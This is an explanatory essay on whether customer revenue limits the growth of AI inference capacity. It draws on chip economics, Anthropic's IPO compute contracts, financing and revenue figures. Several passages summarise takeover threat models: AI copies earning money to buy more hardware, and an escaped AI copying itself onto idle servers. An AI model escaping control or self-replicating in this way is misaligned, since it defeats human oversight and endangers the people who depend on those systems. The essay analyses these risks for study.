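# Paying demand and the growth of AI inference capacity

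## The argument that paying customers set the size of the AI fleet

Inference capacity is the stock of computer chips that can run trained artificial intelligence (AI) models. It limits how much work AI systems can do at any one time, and so how many can work at once. The main buyers of these chips include hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and neoclouds (newer companies, often financed by debt, that rent out AI chips).

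One view is that companies buy AI chips to serve paying customers, so the stock of chips grows as customers adopt AI, and its growth stalls when revenue disappoints. This matters to people who study AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Some of them expect the danger to come from very large numbers of AI systems running at the same time. If this view is right, AI systems will run in such numbers mainly in a world that already relies on them.

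### Training, inference and the chips that do both

The kind of AI model behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training is the calculation that finds good values for the weights. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, such as an answer, a piece of code or one step in a longer task. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on trading computing power, describes training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a cost that recurs with every use. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, treats the trained weights as a non-rival good, so a developer can run them in any number of places without training again.

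Both kinds of work need accelerators, chips built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). High-end accelerators can cost more than $30,000 each, according to figures from the consulting firm Deloitte in Business Today's *AI's next phase to drive higher computing demand, not less, warns Deloitte*. Providers measure and bill model use in tokens, units of text that are each about three quarters of an English word.

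The same accelerator can usually handle both training and inference because the arithmetic is largely the same. In training, the chips run the model, compare its output with a target and then adjust the weights. Inference only runs the model. A company can therefore move chips between the two. *We Do Not Have Enough Compute*, an analyst's article from Creative Strategies, reports that xAI, which makes the Grok models, moved GPUs from training to inference after use grew sharply in India. Location and chip design limit this flexibility. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training benefits greatly from having all the chips in one data center, while inference spreads easily over many sites. Some chips are designed mainly for inference, though Deloitte expects these to add to the general-purpose ones rather than replace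 them.

The inference fleet means all the chips that can run AI models at a given time, regardless of who uses them or for what. It includes chips being used for training, since their owners could switch them to inference. It also includes the many chips outside the leading AI companies. The research organization Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that these chips probably provide most of the world's AI computing power.

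### From chips to copies

A copy is one running instance of a model working on its own task. The number of copies can differ from the number of chips. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) explains that a provider loads a set of weights onto one or more accelerators (a large model may need eight or more) and uses that one set to serve many requests together. Each pass through the weights adds one token to every request in the batch. A larger batch produces more tokens per second in total but fewer for each request, so the operator of a fixed set of chips can choose between fewer fast copies and more slow ones.

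If speed is held constant, the number of AI copies that can run equals the computing power available for inference divided by the computing power each copy needs. In an example from Ord's Forethought essay, each copy uses a hundred times as much computing power to reason through its task, so the same chips can run 1% as many copies.

More chips allow a fleet to run more copies of a model and also allow the training of a better one, so the number of copies doesn't fully measure what the fleet can do. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* models output as proportional to I × T^c, where I is the computing power used for inference, T is the computing power used for training, and c is a constant that Epoch AI puts near 1, with wide uncertainty. At c = 1, doubling both I and T quadruples output. The relation holds only over a limited range, but within it a halt in chip purchases would hold back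 the quality of copies as well as their number.

### The argument in six steps

1. Inference capacity is costly, and it wears out.
2. Companies therefore build it against the revenue that they expect from it.
3. Revenue requires adoption: people and firms have to use AI and pay for it.
4. So the fleet tracks adoption, and its growth can stall.
5. Some arguments for AI takeover need very many copies running at once.
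6. So those arguments apply mainly to worlds where AI is already economically embedded, meaning that firms, governments and households depend on it in daily operation.

The first step of the argument comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, who said in an interview, *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, that people can copy software freely, but the amount of hardware depends on how much somebody spends on it. The analyst firm Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise from $527.6 billion in 2026 to $957.2 billion in 2027, according to ITPro's *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year* (2026).

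Kingsley (2026), in *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads*, modelled a single site with 720 accelerators and a useful life of four years. Recovering the capital made up 87% of the cost of each token, and electricity less than 4%. The exact share is uncertain because Kingsley assumed many of the inputs, including the hardware price, which largely determines the result. The consequence for an owner depends less on these inputs. Idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones, and nobody can store an unused hour and sell it later. Step 1 would fail if chips became so cheap or so durable that their owners could hold large stocks without needing a return.

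The same model shows how an expected return leads to a decision to build. The deployment breaks even at $1.56 per million tokens, but Kingsley assumes a selling price of $0.50, so an investor who expected that price and no gain in efficiency would not build. Volume forecasts matter as much as price forecasts. On one public marketplace that Zhu cites, the busiest hour of the day brings 2.6 times as many tokens as the quietest. Providers cannot load weights fast enough to meet a surge, so they size their fleets for the expected peak plus a margin. If expectations fall, the data center industry can adjust or suspend its plans quickly, according to S&P Global's *2026 Trends in Data Center Services & Infrastructure*, though the power industry is slower. Step 2 fails when the buyer does not need customers, as with a state that builds for military reasons or a company that wants the chips for its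 own research.

Steps 3 and 4 connect spending to use. Step 3 is weak if a few heavy users supply most of the revenue while the rest of the economy goes on as before. Step 4 could fail even if the first three hold, because cheaper chips and more efficient software let capacity grow while spending stays flat. Take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, can also keep chips arriving after forecasts have dropped.

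Step 5 refers to a family of arguments, the best known of which is Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky assumes only that AI reaches roughly human ability, setting aside the older worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In his argument, the danger comes from the number of AIs. He roughly estimates that whoever trains the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In his scenario, the copies earn money, their operators use it to buy or rent more hardware, and the population grows until it rivals humanity in size and resources. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also expects that developers could use their training resources to run millions of instances.

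Karnofsky's first population can run without customers because it uses the chips that trained the model. A defender of the six steps can reply that somebody had to pay for those chips, and did so in the hope of revenue. This reply works only if step 2 holds for training as well as inference.

Some writers who expect takeover put little weight on the number of AI copies. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, claims that one AI can be far more capable than any human, and that large numbers of such AIs would soon follow anyway, because companies start as many instances as they need to meet demand. If a few very able copies could carry out a takeover, Step 5 is no argument against it.

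Step 6 adds the inference that a large fleet means the economy depends on AI. This inference fails if AI companies use most of the chips themselves, or if customers use AI heavily for things they could easily give up.

### Current revenue and expected revenue

Steps 2 to 4 allow a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, owners cannot run more accelerators than this year's revenue from customers pays for. If R is yearly revenue and u is the yearly cost of owning and running one accelerator, the fleet can hold at most R/u accelerators. On Kingsley's assumptions, u is about $27,000, so each billion dollars of yearly revenue would support at most about 38,000 accelerators.

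On the weak reading, expected revenue guides the growth of the fleet. Investors pay for chips now because they expect customers later, and their forecasts can far exceed current sales. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, at a time when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*. (Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, not revenue booked over a year.) Epoch AI also identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing in connection with the buildout. Such a plan fits the weak reading, since lenders routinely advance money against future income, but a cap set by current revenue would rule it out. The strong reading is more plausible as a claim about the long run, when revenue has to cover costs or the lending stops.

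If "expected revenue" may include any hope at all, such as the hope of one day automating most human work, then the weak reading is consistent with a fleet of any size. It limits the fleet's size only if investors revise their hopes when they see what customers do. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes investors who do this. Because the sums are so large and the returns so uncertain, they invest in increments, release products, and reconsider after seeing what the products earn. With such investors, adoption does govern the fleet's size, but after a delay.

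The delay weakens step 6. On the strong reading, a large fleet implies large sales today, but on the weak reading it implies only that investors recently expected them. Investors may take some years to correct a mistaken expectation, and during that time the chips would exist without the embedded economy.

### Size and growth

The claim that the fleet "can stall" means that it can stop growing while the existing chips remain in place. The fleet at the end of a year equals the fleet at the start, plus the chips added, minus the chips retired. Companies pay for the added chips through capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. Disappointing revenue affects capital expenditure first and the size of the fleet only later.

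The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. To illustrate the delay, suppose that purchases have grown at this rate for four years and that every chip lasts four years. The most recent year's purchases then make up about 60% of the fleet's computing power, and the oldest year's about 4%. If buyers now halve their purchases, the fleet still grows by about a quarter over the following year, because so few chips are old enough to retire. It would have grown by 150% if the trend had continued. A severe fall in investment would therefore prevent most of the increase in the number of copies the world could run, without much reducing the current number.

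Owners would also have little reason to switch off their existing chips. If electricity is as small a part of the cost as Kingsley calculates, an owner who has already paid for the hardware is better off renting it out cheaply than leaving it idle. So after a slump, the fleet could still be large and prices low, even if the economy had adopted AI less than the fleet's builders hoped.

### Where large fleets are found

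According to step 6, if the fleet is very large, AI is probably already embedded in the economy, so P(embedded | large fleet) is high. Whether embedding makes the world safer is a separate question. The answer depends on whether takeover is less likely in an economy with a large fleet and embedded AI than in one with the same fleet and little embedding. Someone could therefore accept all six steps and still think takeover is likely.

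Embedding AI systems in the economy could reduce the danger from them or increase it. Long and wide use might give people experience of how the systems fail, and time to build safeguards. It might also give the systems access to companies, machines and weapons, and make them expensive to switch off. Karnofsky expects embedding to happen by default because using AI is profitable, and he treats it as part of the danger. In the Cold Takes essay, he imagines AIs throughout the economy, possibly with direct control over large numbers of robots and weapons.

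He considers the opposite case, in which people create few AIs, even more dangerous in many ways. A single AI that escaped control could then copy itself onto other people's servers with little competition for space. This would require a large number of suitable chips that are idle or used for something other than AI. If steps 1 to 4 hold, companies would not knowingly build such a surplus, but they could be left with one after a boom that ended badly.

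## How expected revenue becomes working chips

A boom can leave a surplus of chips only if companies commit to hardware before they know how much of it customers will use. AI companies do this routinely. A developer forecasts demand and signs contracts that run for years. Its suppliers borrow money and order chips, builders put up the sites and connect them to power, the chips begin operating, and the bills come due. If the expected demand never arrives, who bears the loss depends on how far this process has gone.

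On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the papers for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. The papers describe its main contracts for computing power in unusual detail.

### The forecast

Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its capacity in any quarter therefore reflects the demand it expected a year or more earlier rather than current demand. The company links this advance buying to a jump in its revenue per dollar of computing cost, from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Sales had surged while spending on chips was still set by an older plan.

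When a forecast is too low, Anthropic buys short-term capacity, which typically costs more per unit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links such purchases to the company's move from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third. Revenue meanwhile grew by 47% to almost $17 billion, according to *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026). After paying more because of a shortage, a developer has a reason to order extra capacity the next time, which makes a later surplus more likely.

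A forecast alone is not binding, so the developer loses little more than the time it spent planning if it lowers the forecast before signing anything.

### The contract

Signing moves the risk onto the developer, because many of these agreements are take-or-pay contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* quotes Anthropic's description of the Google agreement, from a draft filing seen by Reuters: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The Amazon agreement works the same way. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports a minimum of $110 billion up to April 2036. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by then, it would still owe the other $30 billion. It can leave only if Amazon commits a material breach, meaning a serious failure to meet its obligations.

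Other agreements are looser. The table uses the terms Tom's Hardware collected from the October filing. Broadcom produces Google's TPUs, SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and Nscale and Lambda are neoclouds.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only on a default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches |
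| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches, or for capacity it has not delivered |
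| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | Roughly $41.3 billion | Until 2034 | In part: Anthropic or Lambda may cancel $34.9 billion if Lambda has no site lease by the deadline |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaches, but with no fixed dollar commitment |

These amounts total $782 billion to $807 billion, the source of press totals near $800 billion. The sum combines minimums that Anthropic must pay, ceilings it may never reach, and estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating the upper figure, which MarketWatch also published, as fixed liabilities. The Broadcom rent and the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums come to about $431 billion, a little over half of the total.

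Other counts agree more closely on committed spending than on total spending. The September draft put the total at $518 billion or more, with about 80% of it, or roughly $414 billion, non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion in seven contracts and classed 70% of it, or $441 billion, as non-cancelable.

Anthropic left the total for its own AI commitments blank in October. It reported $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised the figure to $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total was subject to contractual conditions or termination rights. About $682 billion had no such terms, far more than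 the journalists had counted as firm. The October filing mentioned further deals without describing them, and these probably account for much of the difference.

Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than Anthropic has promised its compute suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign non-cancelable multiyear deals with a minimum spend, which would shift some of the risk to them. In the S-1, it told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

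If customers leave at this point, Anthropic's shareholders take the first loss. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that by the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its share sale in November and a private placement (a sale of shares to chosen investors) raised another $107.3 billion, although some of that went to existing shareholders selling their stakes. The buyers in the private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, the company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. Several of Anthropic's suppliers could therefore lose money as both creditors and owners if its revenue disappoints.

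### The supplier's borrowing and orders

Once a contract is signed, the supplier has to pay for the chips. Hyperscalers have bought most of theirs with cash from their existing businesses, but that cash is running short. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They have told investors to expect a combined $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year, and more in 2027. Their combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) fell to about $62 billion in the twelve months to September, from $209 billion in the previous twelve months. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter.

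The hyperscalers also sign their own long contracts. Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Amazon defended its spending by telling investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. Meta has no cloud business of comparable size to support its spending. It expects its Muse AI model, which is expensive to run, to become profitable after costs fall more than tenfold and sales are large.

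A cloud company's order backlog is the value of signed orders it has yet to deliver, and many of those orders come from AI developers who are themselves betting on future sales. The cloud industry's backlog reached $2.5 trillion in the autumn of 2026, up from $2 trillion three months earlier, according to Nvidia figures reported in Bhagat's *NVIDIA's AI Cloud Revenues Nearly Triple*. Anthropic alone accounts for about a tenth of that backlog if it includes all of the company's minimum commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Lenders to a cloud company can therefore take its backlog as evidence that developers expect customers, but how reliable the orders are depends on whether the developers can pay.

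The deals with Broadcom rely more openly on debt. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports that banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion of financing in October 2026. A new company set up only for this deal will use the money to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.

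If Anthropic stops paying rent, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom has promised to top up the proceeds to 72.5% of the outstanding debt, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Suppose that $40 billion is outstanding and the chips sell for $15 billion. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, so it pays $14 billion and the lenders lose $11 billion. The sale price could be low, because fewer companies can use TPUs than can use Nvidia's chips. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk in the wider financial system.

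Broadcom may also lend its customer Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease Broadcom chips, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic would borrow by issuing convertible notes, a form of debt that the lender can exchange for shares. UA.News reports an interest rate of 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. In that case, Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Missing those conditions would therefore make capacity that Anthropic had already ordered more expensive. Amazon's financing for Anthropic, by contrast, releases up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity, regardless of customer demand.

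### The site and its power

Spending adds capacity only after someone finishes a building and connects it to electricity, so delays can hold up a buyer who still wants the chips. *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, from the Taiwanese news site udn, reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in its third quarter, against about $50 billion planned, because outside providers delivered some capacity late. The lower figure did not reflect weak demand. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two of the neoclouds that supply Microsoft, each fell by about 5% after the announcement.

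During construction, the supplier carries more of the risk than the developer. Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, and Anthropic can drop any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. A neocloud that has borrowed to build therefore owes interest before it receives any rent. If the developer goes bankrupt in the meantime, the neocloud's owners and lenders are left with an unfinished site.

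Some of the loss can also fall on people who have nothing to do with AI. New sites often need stronger power lines and more generation. IBTimes UK reports that in June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission began pressing grid operators about the rules that determine who pays for these. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades that connect its own data centers, but it is still working out how to handle capacity it leases in existing ones.

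### The break-even condition

Once the chips run, they have to earn back their price before they wear out or become obsolete. Suppose that a company spends K on chips that last L years, and that its investors require a yearly return r. Equal yearly payments that repay the money with that return are

C = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

This is the formula for mortgage payments. For $100 billion of chips with a five-year life and a 10% return, C is about $26 billion a year. Power, staff and other running costs, O, are additional.

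Not every chip earns money all the time. Let V be the yearly revenue that the chips would bring in at current prices if all of them worked for paying customers every hour of the year. Let b be the share of hours in which they are busy, and s the share of those busy hours that customers pay for. The investment breaks even if

V × b × s ≥ C + O

These figures assume $100 billion of chips and a 10% return, and exclude running costs. The last two columns give the V the owner needs.

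| Chip life | Yearly capital charge | V if chips are busy 70% of the time and customers pay for all of it | V if chips are busy 70% of the time and customers pay for half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40 billion | $57 billion | $115 billion |
| 4 years | $32 billion | $45 billion | $90 billion |
| 5 years | $26 billion | $38 billion | $75 billion |
| 6 years | $23 billion | $33 billion | $66 billion |

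The required return matters less than the other inputs. Over five years, raising it from 5% to 15% increases the yearly charge from about $23 billion to $30 billion, while halving the share of hours that customers pay for doubles the revenue each paid hour must bring in. Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. It can operate with such a low share because its paid hours bring in so much revenue.

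Buildings lower the annual cost because they last longer than chips. Google put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of around six years, and the rest into data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. If the data centers last 20 years on average, $100 billion split this way costs about $19 billion a year at a 10% cost of capital. But useful lives are accounting estimates, and if better chips make the servers worthless after three years, the annual cost rises to about $30 billion.

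At the lower rate, the four companies' planned spending for 2026 alone would need to return about $140 billion a year to pay for itself. Some of that spending is not for AI, such as Amazon's spending on its retail business, and some of the return could come from sources other than selling AI, such as Meta's advertising.

Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer, rather than the cloud company, has to meet the break-even condition. The cloud company can count the contracted hours as sold even when the chips sit idle, provided that the developer can pay. The developer has to earn enough from its own customers to cover the payments by the dates in the contract.

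### When the bills fall due

Anthropic pays for most capacity as suppliers make it available, so its payments start well below their later level. In the year to September 2027, it owes $70.7 billion in computing payments, compared with about $68 billion in revenue if each quarter matches the third. The payments would exceed revenue at that pace, even before wages and other costs, although Anthropic's cash could cover them almost twice.

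Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The annual computing bill rises after the first year, with the rest averaging about $117 billion a year. Revenue has to rise by more than 70% from its third-quarter pace just to match that. Anthropic may well manage this, since it recently multiplied its half-year revenue by 14, but it could not do so with only the customers it had when it signed the commitments.

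Tom's Hardware reached a similar figure from the contracts, estimating that the five largest would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything. SpaceXAI's fees at full delivery make up more than a third of that, and Anthropic can stop paying them on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end. If demand fell short in 2027, Anthropic would probably give up this capacity first. SpaceXAI would keep the chips and have to find another tenant, so its owners would bear the loss and the fleet would stay the same size.

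### Investing ahead of returns in the GATE model

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, describes an extreme case of building ahead of revenue. A single planner decides each year how much of the economy's output people consume and how much goes into chips, research and other capital. The planner maximizes the total value of future consumption, giving less weight to later years. More computing power automates more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. Chips can therefore be worth buying long before they earn anything. The model slows this process by making computing power more expensive to add when the planner adds a lot at once.

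Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion plan for Stargate, the data center project of OpenAI and its partners. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in computing power could exceed 10% of world economic output, but calls its findings preliminary.

In an optional version of GATE, the planner does not know how much computing power automation requires, so it starts with several possibilities and a probability for each. As larger AI models show how many tasks AI can do, the planner discards the possibilities that no longer fit and revises its spending. This uncertainty tends to make investment lower or later than it would be with perfect knowledge. The weak reading of the demand argument describes investors similarly, except that GATE's planner learns from what AI can do, while real investors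 also watch what customers pay for.

GATE supports the claim that building ahead of revenue can be rational, but it is little help in predicting how far ahead real companies will build. Its planner counts every benefit to society as a return, whereas a company counts only what it can charge for. The model also has no competing firms, prices or interest rates, so it leaves out the risk that customers cancel or lenders refuse to lend. The gap between $25 trillion and actual spending could come from these omissions, from investors' doubts about automation, or from mistakes in the model, and the result alone does not show which.

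### Current sales or expectations

Anthropic's purchases in 2026 confirm that a company's current revenue does not cap its new orders. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Its revenue over those six months was $16.3 billion.

Sales still matter a great deal because they are forecasters' best evidence. Anthropic's commitments jumped in the same months as its revenue, which is consistent with good sales raising forecasts and higher forecasts raising orders. One company's boom is weak evidence that poor sales would cut orders equally fast. Anthropic may also be atypical. Nvidia expects the major AI developers to provide only about 15% of its data center revenue this year, and hyperscalers can help fund their purchases with profits from older businesses.

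For much of 2026, supply rather than demand limited the fleet. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more than it could supply, and the rent for one of Nvidia's newer GPUs, the B300, had risen by more than 60% since its introduction. Under those conditions, the fleet grows as fast as factories, builders and power companies allow. A modest fall in expected demand would shorten the queue for chips before it reduced the number delivered.

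Demand therefore affects chip orders mainly through companies' expectations, and their ability to pay for those chips mainly through current sales. Years can pass between ordering and paying, and contracts limit how much a company can adjust in the meantime. About three quarters of Anthropic's commitments, for example, have no special condition or right of termination that would let it withdraw if it lost confidence in its forecast.

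## How AI use and AI revenue have grown since 2023

Companies base much of their demand forecasts on how quickly sales and use have been rising. Revenue, the number of people and firms using AI, and the number of tokens providers process have all grown, but at very different rates. How closely inference capacity has tracked demand therefore depends on which measure of demand is used.

### Revenue

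Anthropic's accounts are the most reliable evidence, because the company filed them with the US securities regulator. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, about 12 times the 2024 figure, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). The quarterly figures below come from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), except those for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which are calculated by subtraction from totals for longer periods.

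| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.38 billion | – |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.05 billion | +48% |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | +131% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | +144% |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | +47% |

Anthropic's run rate, or annualized revenue, rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to about $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. That growth makes it less likely that the slower third quarter meant demand for Anthropic's products was nearing saturation, a possibility raised in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The blogger thezvi attributes the slow quarter mainly to rivals' models having caught up. If so, some customers were choosing other AI companies rather than using less AI.

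When revenue is growing fast, a run rate can be far above the revenue of the past year. Anthropic's run rate of $71 billion in September was about twice the $35 billion it had booked over the previous 12 months. The run rate is the better figure to compare with the fleet, since both describe one moment, though a single strong month can inflate the run rate.

OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts. In June 2025, it announced recurring revenue of $10 billion a year, up from about $5.5 billion in 2024, according to Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*. Its finance chief later put annualized revenue at more than $20 billion for the end of 2025. The News' *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* (2026) gives a more exact $21.4 billion for that date, citing the news site The Information, and more than $25 billion for the end of February 2026.

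Most later figures come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. They put OpenAI's run rate above $40 billion in August, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). They put its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources put the run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to its article carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Reuters could not verify that report, but its own source had given the same figure for September, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

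These leaks are at least consistent with one another. At a steady run rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, bringing its 2026 revenue to about $35 billion. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which also implies about $35 billion for 2026.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates are not directly comparable. OpenAI adds the revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use. In the autumn of 2026, investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI calculated a run rate of $70 billion instead of $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026).

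Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud marketplaces. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic lists these fees among its costs, so its revenue probably includes them even though it never receives the money.

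### People and firms

ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users in June 2025. By that October it had more than 800 million, according to Inc. Russia (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI claimed more than a billion across all its products. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, were paying for ChatGPT by November, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Those figures imply nearly 1.2 billion weekly users.

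A count of weekly users gives the same weight to someone who asks one question and to a programmer who runs several AI agents (systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks) all day. It also leaves out people who use only a rival product. Google's Gemini app reached a billion users in October 2026, but many of them probably also use ChatGPT, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

OpenAI's revenue has recently grown faster than its number of users. Between June 2025 and August 2026, its weekly users roughly doubled and its annualized revenue roughly quadrupled, so yearly revenue per weekly user rose from about $20 to about $40. Part of that increase came from coding tools, which do much more work per person than a chatbot does.

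Companies' counts of their business customers are less reliable. OpenAI claimed more than two million business customers in August 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Yet Liberal.gr reports three million paying businesses for June 2025, probably because the original figure counted individuals with business accounts. Such totals also cover only one supplier's customers, so they don't measure what share of all firms use AI.

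The US Census Bureau surveys a sample of firms to measure the share that use AI. It changed its question in November 2025, so a rise across that date could come from the new wording rather than from new users. Even with consistent wording, the survey would count a firm with one chatbot subscription the same as a firm that uses AI agents for most of its programming.

Much of Anthropic's revenue growth appears to have come from existing customers. At the end of September 2026, it had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier. It reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Its total revenue over 12 months had grown thirteenfold. If the retention figure represents all its customers, about two thirds of its revenue came from firms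 that were already buying a year earlier. A survey that asked only whether firms used AI would have recorded no change at these firms.

### Tokens

Google publishes how many tokens its models process through its application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send them requests. The count was 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, according to Expansión's *Alphabet supera los 100,000 mdd en un solo trimestre por primera vez* (2025), and 22 billion in July 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi* (2026). By October 2026, it was nearly 32 billion, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). This is an increase from about 300 trillion tokens per 30-day month to 1.4 quadrillion.

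The API count leaves out most of what Google's models do inside its own products, such as its search engine. In January 2026, Microsoft had more than 250 customers on track to process over a trillion tokens each that year on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, according to The Tribune's *We've built an AI business larger than some of our biggest franchises* (2026). If they all did, they would process at least 250 trillion tokens. Google's API handled as much in under six days at its October pace, but Microsoft's figure is a minimum that covers only its largest customers, so the comparison is weak evidence of which company is ahead.

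Even a complete count would not show how many chips the work requires. If T is the number of tokens per second, c the calculation that each token takes, p the calculations per second that one chip can do at its peak, and e the share of that peak it achieves in practice, then

chips needed = T × c / (p × e)

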